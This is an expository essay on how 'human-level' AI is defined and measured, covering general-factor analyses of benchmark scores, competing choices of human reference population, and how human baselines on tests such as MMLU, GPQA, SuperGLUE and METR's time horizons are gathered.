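A general factor across models need not mean that any of them has a general ability. More expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and stereos because the manufacturer had more money to spend on each, not because one part of the car improves all three. Developers who use more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, could likewise be improving many separate abilities at once.

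Suppose mathematics and translation are completely unrelated skills, but both improve with compute. The table gives made-up scores for 12 models, with mathematics first.

| Training compute | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 / 30 | 30 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 10 / 10 |
| Medium | 60 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 40 |
| Large | 90 / 90 | 90 / 70 | 70 / 90 | 70 / 70 |

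Across all 12 models, the two scores correlate at 0.86, and one component accounts for 93 per cent of the variance. Within any row the correlation is zero, so a model that is good at mathematics for its size is no more likely than the others to be good at translation.

Real benchmark data mix models of very different sizes and ages. Epoch AI warns that this raises the correlations it reports, because it expects models released years apart to differ on almost any task. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the trend over time from its five benchmarks, the largest component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and time therefore explain some of the pattern, but much of it remains. Some of the rest could still come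 from compute, because models of the same size can train on very different amounts of data.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for scale. When he adds model size to his analysis and converts the scores to stretch differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the dominant factor splits into three, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But the same conversion without model size gives almost the same shares: 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The conversion, rather than model size, seems to split the factor, so this part of his evidence is weaker than he suggests.

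But comparing models with equal compute can hide a real general ability. If more compute increases a general ability that improves scores on every test, models with equal compute will have about the same amount of it, and the correlations between their scores will shrink. A correlation of zero within each row is therefore consistent with the car manufacturer explanation but doesn't prove it.

### The argument from prediction

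Defenders of a single dimension can reply that it predicts results on tests not used to measure it. Kearns' own data offer some support. He withheld each of his 19 sets of puzzles in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used these estimates, along with the lower-scoring 80 per cent of results on the withheld set, to predict the remaining results. The estimates predicted better than model size on all 19 sets. When he extracted principal components, as Epoch AI's analysis does, the average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for model size. He used five components, but the first always accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variance. His preferred method, which spreads the variance over several abilities, had a lower error (1.16), but the improvement was not statistically significant.

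*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, compares its combined capability scores with the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which measure a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. The combined scores predicted the time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, which makes them useful for estimating how a new model will do before testing it.

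Prediction alone can't show what the dimension is, however. A car's price also predicts how good its brakes are, as long as manufacturers of more expensive cars spend more on every part. Epoch AI makes the same point by contrasting two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

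If AI systems have one general ability, skills that developers neglect should improve along with the rest, but those skills should lag in the contingent world, where scores rise together only because developers work on many skills separately. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The scores may well reflect both some general ability and a good deal of separate work on individual skills.

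### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be for a developer to train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and then test every copy on all the skills. If training in coding also improved legal reasoning and music theory by a similar amount, that would favour a common ability. Gains only in skills that share steps with coding would favour overlapping processes, and gains only in coding would favour a contingent link between the skills.

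Existing data only hint at an answer. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at next-word prediction (−0.50). This suggests that a developer can improve one ability at the expense of another, but the tuned models also differed in other ways. Kearns recommends intervening inside models, for instance on the circuits linked to a capability. If disabling one circuit lowered every score, that circuit might be the source of a general ability, or the model might just use it to read the questions.

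In research on people, general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95. Researchers could also check this for AI systems by extracting one factor from mathematics and coding tests and another from social and creative tests, then seeing whether the two factors rank models in the same order. *AGC-Bench* gives a reason to doubt that they would agree as closely as they do in people, because its creativity factor remains after the analysis removes differences in reasoning. But the measure of reasoning may have been too imperfect to remove those differences completely.

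Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that doesn't overlap with the training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A correlation would be hard to explain in the contingent world, because nobody would have worked on that skill. Outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual without seeing the training data. Tests on which leading models do badly also tend to attract more attention than those on which they do as expected. Developers are in a better position to run this test because they can leave a subject out of training.

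## Which humans are the reference for "human-level"?

Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The developers see no problem, because most people would fail too. Whether the announcement is true depends on which humans the AI was supposed to match, which the five-slot schema specifies with the population *H* and the percentile *q*.

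Definitions of AGI compare machines with very different groups of people. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who include Legg, object that this leaves open "which people?" They mostly use adults who have the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AGI with a well-educated adult. If that means someone with at least a bachelor's degree, it describes 37 per cent of Americans aged 25 and over, according to the census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024).

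The most demanding references go beyond ordinary experts. Morris and colleagues' top level requires a system to outperform every living person. Yampolskiy also considers humanity as a single agent, a higher standard still because people can do things together that none of them could do alone, such as build an airliner. He adds that people can't combine their skills in one mind, but developers could in principle combine many programs' abilities in one AI.

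The table shows roughly what each reference would demand of a system that translates Finnish into English.

| Reference | What the system has to match |
|---|---|
| Typical adult | Almost nothing, since most adults know no Finnish |
| Well-educated adult | Still almost nothing outside Finland |
| Skilled adult | An ordinary person who knows both languages |
| Expert | A good professional translator |
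| Best living person | The best translator of Finnish alive |
| All humans together | The best translators, poets and historians working as a team |

The first four rows would be nearly the same for a task such as recognising a friend's face. The choice of people matters most for skills that few people have, and many AI benchmarks test such skills.

### How far apart the human scores are

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, got 34.5 per cent right. The paper estimates that experts would get 89.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9 per cent, which is above human level if the reference is the Mechanical Turk workers, but less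 than half the estimated expert score.

The raw scores make these groups look closer than they are, because each question has four options and guessing alone yields 25 per cent. If a test-taker knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives about 13 per cent for the online workers, 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 86 per cent for the experts.

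The expert score of 89.8 per cent on MMLU is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues looked up how well people at the 95th percentile do on the exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87 per cent on the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess where they found no figure. People who sit a medical licensing exam have studied medicine for years, so the 95th percentile among them is far above the 95th percentile of all adults. The estimate also averages the scores of strong doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, each in their own field, so probably no one person would score 89.8 per cent on the whole test.

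GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows a similar gap between specialists and skilled non-specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34 per cent right, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average and having web access. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after excluding questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

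Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original human scores cannot serve as a baseline for Diamond, because the selection guarantees the reviewers a perfect score and lowers the non-experts' score. A fair comparison needs people whose answers were not used to select the questions. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put the average expert score on Diamond at about 70 per cent.

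| | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| People without the expertise | 34.5% | 34% |
| Experts | 89.8% (estimate) | 65%, or 74% without flawed questions |
| A leading model when the test appeared | GPT-3: 43.9% | GPT-4: 39% (Diamond) |
| Recent leading models | Above 90% | 95.45% (Diamond) |

The recent MMLU figure comes from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026). The 95.45 per cent is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores are close to the maximum.

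The choice between experts and non-experts as the reference therefore no longer changes the verdict on either test, but it will on harder ones. Phan and colleagues' benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions at the frontier of knowledge in dozens of subjects. A typical adult would presumably answer very few of them correctly. A perfect score would match the pooled knowledge of many specialists, so requiring one for "human-level" would come close to using all humans together as the reference.

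### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a series of levels instead of a single reference. They rate systems by performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. The series also includes a level 0, below the five levels in the table, for tools without AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Threshold on a task | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
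|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

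A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the September 2023 ratings, so the last column is out of date. A general system earns a level by reaching its threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think the required share should be very high but probably not 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they decline to name a figure.

The ladder helps sort competing definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, level 2 to Legg's definition, and level 4 to OpenAI's standard of replacing human labour. A system at level 2 would be AGI by Legg's definition but two levels short of OpenAI's.

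For levels 2 to 4, the paper counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, because writing better Finnish than people who know none is no achievement. But it gives the same level very different meanings on different tasks. Suppose that of 1,000 adults in a town, 950 can read and ten can translate Finnish. A system at the median of the readers and a system at the median of the translators would both be rated Competent, but the first does better than 52.5 per cent of the town (475 readers and the 50 adults who can't read) and the second does better than 99.5 per cent (five translators and the 990 adults who can't translate Finnish).

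The rule also needs a definition of who counts as skilled. A chess program at the median of everyone who knows the rules would be a weak player, while one at the median of tournament players would beat nearly everyone who knows the rules. Morris and colleagues don't say where to draw the line, and one of their ratings seems inconsistent with the rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people could draw. By their definition, it would have to match the top tenth of people who can draw, which is a much harder test.

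### Ten medians and one person

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues (including Morris and Legg), instead compares systems with adults who have finished upper secondary education, whether or not they have practised the skill being tested. It proposes testing ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Each person and system gets one score per faculty, and a system's profile shows the percentage of the human sample it outperforms on each.

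Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but the half it beats at reasoning is not the same half it beats at social cognition. The ten medians describe a composite person, and few real people match that composite in every area.

One person in 1,024 scores above all ten medians if the scores are independent, and 1 in 11 does if the scores are normal and every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly as mental tests do in people. By symmetry, the same proportion scores below all ten medians in each case.

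Suppose a person's score on faculty *i* is

*X*ᵢ = (*G* + *S*ᵢ) / √2,

where *G* is the same for all ten faculties and *S*ᵢ is specific to one of them. *G* and the ten *S* values are eleven independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of each score's variance comes from *G*, so any two faculties correlate at 0.5. The median score is zero, so the person is above the median on faculty *i* when *S*ᵢ is greater than −*G*.

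To be above the median on all ten, the person needs −*G* to be smaller than all ten *S* values. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, −*G* behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −*G* is the smallest is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

By the same reasoning, one person in 11 is above the median on none of the ten faculties, one in 11 on exactly one, and so on up to all ten. A system exactly at the median on all ten would beat 9 per cent of people at everything and lose to another 9 per cent at everything. The remaining 82 per cent would each be better than the system at some things and worse at others.

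Ten people in 11 would therefore fail a bar set at the median for every faculty. The exact figure depends on the correlation between scores. This may be higher for faculties than for single tests, because pooling several tests removes some of the noise, but even at a correlation of 0.8, only about 23 per cent of people would pass. For half the sample to pass at a correlation of 0.5, the assessor would have to lower the mark on each faculty from the median to about the 14th percentile.

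Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which they say could match almost anyone in the sample. This claim is better supported, although under the same assumptions about one person in 15 would still beat the system at something. Only about one in 100,000 would be at least as good at everything. Burnell and colleagues think even this result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

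One strict test of "human-level" ability requires a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty in a best score is difficult to estimate. The best score also tends to rise with the number of people tested, so a developer could make the test easier by recruiting fewer people. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

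The composite suits a question about which kinds of work a system could do, because an employer can hire a careful planner for one job and someone with good social skills for another. A system meant for both jobs competes with two different people. The composite is misleading as a standard for matching a typical person, who falls short of it. To test for such a match, an assessor could compare the system with each participant and report how many it equals on all ten faculties, on nine, and so on. Burnell and colleagues' data would already support this comparison.

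### The effect of leaving people out

The education requirement changes little in the United States. According to the census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?*, 9 per cent of adults aged 25 and over there have no high-school diploma. If all of them scored below everyone else, excluding them would move the median to the 54.5th percentile of all adults. In a country where 60 per cent of adults had not finished upper secondary school, the same rule could move the median as far as the 80th percentile. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample but don't name the country or region it should represent.

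AI researchers often compare AI systems with whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers, as Romero and colleagues complain. Many of these people are what psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and they may be unusual in their knowledge and their familiarity with tests. A large sample doesn't solve the problem. One set of results for ICAR, a free reasoning test, covers nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but about three-quarters were in the United States, most were students and their average age was 26.

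An unrepresentative sample can set the human bar too high or too low, depending on the task. Romero and colleagues suggest that the 15-year-olds who take the international school test PISA might be above the world average in monitoring their own thinking but below it in everyday knowledge. Adding people from more countries would probably lower the human score on a school mathematics test but might raise it on a test about growing crops. The questions may also favour some people, and Romero and colleagues say attempts to make culture-free tests have basically failed.

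### A scale based on the world population

Romero and colleagues propose using everyone alive as the reference. Because testing a sample of the world would be very expensive, they take existing test results, estimate how the rest of humanity would have done, and build scales on which each level corresponds to a share of the world population.

They start with questions for which the success rate of some group of people is already known, and keep only those that make sense without pictures.

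| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, a mathematics and science test | Pupils of about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Mostly students and other young people | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | Britons aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

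A language model then rates the demands of each question using the rubrics of a system called ADeLe. ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above, that cover abilities such as logical reasoning and kinds of knowledge such as natural science. One question might demand a lot of quantitative reasoning and hardly any social understanding. The ratings do not depend on who answers the question.

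Next, language models estimate how many people in the world could answer a question. One PISA question gives a formula linking a man's step length to his steps per minute, and asks for the walking speed of someone whose steps are 0.8 metres long. The answer is 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour, and 19 per cent of the pupils got it right. The prompt contains the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils. The model has to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person in the world would answer correctly, with instructions to consider factors such as access to schooling, what adults forget after leaving school, and mental decline in old age.

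If *p* is the estimated share of the world population that succeeds, the level of the question is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*).

The base *B* determines how much rarer success becomes with each level. ADeLe assumed a base of 10 for every ability, so one person in ten would succeed at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Romero and colleagues check this for each ability, using only questions on which that ability is the main demand. They plot estimated difficulty against the ADeLe ratings, fit a straight line and derive the base from its slope. The bases differ greatly between abilities.

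| Ability | Base | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention and search | 17 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |

An AI system at level 3 in both volume and knowledge would therefore be far more exceptional in volume. After making the scales comparable, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

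The figures in the last column are much less certain than they look. The bases reflect only the slopes of the fitted lines, but the lines also start at different heights. With both included, level 3 in volume is about ten times rarer than level 3 in knowledge, rather than 250 times. Romero and colleagues also use another version of the formula, which multiplies each success rate by the square root of the base and would change 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 5,800. Each line is also fitted to at most five points, one for the average difficulty at each level.

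A base close to 1 means that difficulty hardly changes from one level to the next. At the estimated base for spatial reasoning, about a third of the world population would succeed even at level 5. Romero and colleagues reply that ADeLe's upper levels for these abilities are too easy and need harder questions. This is plausible, but the ratings may also not track what people find difficult. For social cognition, the line slopes downwards, so questions with higher ratings seem easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few examples at levels 3 and 4.

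### Language models as judges of humanity

The method depends on whether language models can estimate how well people would do. Nobody knows the true success rates for the world's population, so Romero and colleagues test the models on a smaller problem. They give a model the success rate of one group, such as younger test-takers, and ask it to estimate the rate among everyone who took the same test.

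On ICAR, the five models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the group would have been off by about 7 points, so the models improved accuracy. On TIMSS, where the groups were countries, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while assuming no difference was off by about 13. The models' estimates also followed the true order of difficulty less closely than the countries' own results did. The averages may not cover exactly the same questions and groups, but most of the models seem to have made the TIMSS figures less accurate.

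Extrapolating from one country's pupils to all the pupils is also much easier than extrapolating from pupils to all of humanity. When the models estimated the world's success rates on the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and those of the other four models by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average. The world's true success rates are unknown, but the models' estimates can't all be close to them.

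The errors also vary systematically between groups of countries. The models' estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the real results in a group that includes the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The correction for Western samples therefore works worst for many of the people those samples leave out.

Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method is sensitive to cultural distance and not simply unreliable. They suggest that the models misjudge the order in which schools in Singapore, Korea and Finland teach their subjects. Knowing where a method fails is useful, but it doesn't improve the estimates for Egypt. Cultural distance also doesn't fully explain the results, since Finland is as Western and rich as Ireland, which is in the group with the higher correlation. Romero and colleagues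 expect better models and more data to improve the results, and present the work as a first step that others can criticise and replace.

Even with perfect estimates, using the world population as the reference is open to objection. It includes babies and people with dementia, so an AI system may reach "human-level" more easily by this standard than by comparison with healthy, educated adults, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 15 per cent of people are too young or too ill to answer anything. The median of the whole population is then the 41st percentile of everyone else. The effect on the levels is much smaller. If half of the others can answer a question, including the 15 per cent lowers its success rate from 50 to 42.5 per cent, which shifts the question by 0.07 of a level on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

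Romero and colleagues answer that they need the world population only to fix the unit, much as people once fixed the metre by the size of the Earth. Once the scale exists, researchers can place any group on it, such as nurses, Finnish teenagers or adults with a degree, and compare an AI system with whichever group matters. This is a good answer to the worry about babies, provided the estimates behind the scale are sound. But the scale then can't provide a threshold for "human-level", so anyone who calls a system that still has to choose a group of people and a percentile within it.

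## How does the way human performance is measured move the bar?

Two laboratories could compare the same AI system with the median nurse under different conditions. One might pay its nurses well and give them an afternoon and their usual reference books, while the other pays little, allows ten minutes and forbids books. The second laboratory's nurses would probably score lower, so the system might reach human level there but not in the first, even though both laboratories chose the same population and percentile.

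The conditions *C* in the schema include time, tools and attempts. A human baseline also depends on how many people took part and how researchers recruited them, trained them and combined their answers.

### The first "superhuman" language scores

By 2023 the best AI systems scored higher than people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English-language understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined where the human scores came from and concluded that the comparisons were unfair (*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, 2023).

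On almost every task, the systems answered the whole test and people answered only a small part of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100 questions, 3 per cent of the test, and scored 89.0. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4. But a random sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so people may have scored lower only because their questions were harder.

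Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. On one SuperGLUE task they averaged individual scores, while on most of the others they took a majority vote, usually among five people. This choice can change the human score considerably. The table shows the effect if five people each answer 80 per cent of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently.

| How researchers combine five people's answers | Human score |
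|---|---|
| Average of the individual scores | 80% |
| Majority vote | 94% |
| Correct if at least one person is correct | 99.97% |

A system that scores 90 per cent is above the average but below the majority vote. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting helps them less than it does here. The last row also applies to a system that gets five attempts at each question and receives credit if any is correct.

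Recruitment and training pushed the human scores both up and down. For six of the tasks, workers practised on 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker took the real test, which raised the scores. But the workers had far less practice than the leading systems, which had trained specifically for the benchmark.

Reported pay for workers ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and pay for some tasks was not reported. The lowest-paid workers did a reading task, on which they scored 91.7 and the best system scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to the gap. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from pay rates alone how much pay mattered.

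SQuAD 1.1, another reading test, measured human performance by comparing one worker's answer with those of other workers. Each was asto highlight the shortest phrase that answered the question. Someone who highlighted "in the spring of 1920" when the others chose "1920" would not get the point for an exact match. The best system led people by 8.3 points on exact match, and some of that lead probably reflects disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends.

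### Official answers that people reject

A human baseline also depends on the answer key. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad, so a careful reader loses a point.

Errors in a test's official answers can raise a system's score if it has trained on answers from the same source. If 10 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a person who answers every question correctly scores 90 per cent. A system that has learned to repeat some of the answer-writers' mistakes might score 95 per cent and look superhuman as a result.

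In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people agree with benchmarks' official answers. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and recruited 117 people online. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions (88 per cent) and lowest on whether a remark is supportive (45 per cent).

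Guessing would yield 50 per cent on the second of these, which is higher than the human score, so a system could beat the human bar by guessing. One of the remarks, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

The study is small, with about ten responses per item. People also rated each option on a slider instead of choosing one, so an ordinary multiple-choice test might give somewhat different figures. Even so, agreement below chance is a strong sign that the task's answer key doesn't describe what most people think.

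Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. If 70 per cent of people find a remark supportive and 30 per cent don't, a model that always says "supportive" agrees with the majority but does not reproduce the disagreement. They intend the comparison for claims that a system is human-like, especially on questions with no correct answer. In mathematics, a claim of human-level performance needs a correct answer key and a human score measured against it, because a common answer can still be wrong.

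### Task length in human time

METR's time horizon uses human working time as the unit for measuring an AI system's ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to write code that makes a trading tool run 30 times faster.

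For the longer tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. They are not allowed to use AI tools on most of the tasks, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating.

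The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25 per cent.

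METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. With logarithms to base 2 and *β* equal to 1, it would succeed on 27 per cent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 73 per cent of tasks half as long. Multiplying every *t* by some factor multiplies *h* by the same factor, even though the model's successes and failures don't change. Ordinary averages would therefore lengthen the horizons by about 25 per cent.

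### Failed attempts and missing measurements

On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates task length. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long. A statistician could instead treat the third attempt as evidence that the task can take more than six hours, which would raise the estimated length.

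Kwa and colleagues leave out failed human attempts when estimating how long a task takes people, because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. The researchers accept that excluding failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what models can do.

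The same method gives METR's human contractors a 50 per cent horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Epoch AI notes that they succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, therefore proposes a human-relative horizon that compares models with the contractors' actual success rate instead of a fixed 50 per cent. Models have improved much more steeply on that measure than on the fixed one.

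OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, longer than the contractors' 1.5 hours, if that figure is accurate. METR thinks the contractors' figure is artificially low because of their incentives, but it is hard to say by how much without paying people in a way that rewards persistence.

For many tasks, nobody has a valid human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically has about four attempts per task and relies on an expert's estimate for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks. The gaps are concentrated among long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it released the current version of its task suite.

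Expert estimates of how long tasks take can be far off. Kwa and colleagues had contractors complete four software fixes that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Two other fixes, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours. Six fixes are too few to show whether estimates for eight-hour tasks are reliable.

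Human data are scarcest at the task lengths where the newest models' time horizons fall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Even METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures may differ. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) identified task selection as the most important source of uncertainty, though the note's author felt least certain about noise in the task lengths.

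Human time can also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks for AI systems and compared the results with METR's human times. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One reason may be that people need time to get started. In recordings of 50 attempts that METR watched, people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

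### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects took to fix a handful of real issues, and asked outside contractors to fix the same ones. They have times from both groups for only four fixes. The last column adds a fixed 80 minutes to the maintainer's time, for reasons explained below.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Maintainer plus 80 minutes |
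|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 85 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 100 min |
| 9 (part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 85 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 85 min |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. Their work on issue 8 was also worse, and the maintainers would not have accepted the fix without changes. The contractors were competent engineers, but they had to learn how the project worked, and some didn't know the tools it used.

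Claude Opus 4.5's stated horizon of 320 minutes is measured in contractor time. If contractors always took five times as long as maintainers, it would equal 64 minutes of a maintainer's time, and if they took 18 times as long, it would equal about 18 minutes. By the same ratios, a system that could do half the jobs that take a maintainer an hour would have a horizon of five to 18 hours in contractor time.

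However, a constant ratio fits the four fixes badly. If we instead assume that contractors need about 80 minutes to find their way around the code and then work as fast as maintainers, we get the predictions in the last column, which are all within 16 minutes of the real times. On this assumption, an hour of a maintainer's work takes a contractor two hours and 20 minutes, and a horizon of 320 contractor minutes converts to four maintainer hours, whereas a constant ratio can give 18 minutes. Four fixes are too few to show which conversion is right for long tasks.

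The gap should also be smaller on METR's regular tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge. A constant ratio would shift the trend without changing its slope. METR estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, a factor of five amounts to about ten months of progress and a factor of 18 to about 18 months.

METR found that contractors' times predicted the tested AI models' success on these issues much better than maintainers' times did. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but none of the models completed it in about 30 runs. METR therefore advises readers to treat a two-hour horizon as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employer who reads it as two hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much.

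### The limits of equal conditions

Testing people and AI systems under the same conditions makes comparisons fairer, and METR generally gives both the same instructions and tools. But this can't remove every difference. If neither may use the internet, the model can still draw on what it learned from the internet in training, while the person has only her own memory. If both may search, the person still needs time to read what she finds.

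Giving people and AI the same amount of one resource can also leave them unequal in another. Agents usually finish METR's tasks several times faster than people, so an equal time limit either rushes the people or gives the AI more time than it needs. Equal spending has a bigger effect, because the AI could often make ten attempts for the price of one human attempt. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80 per cent of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would charge for the same task.

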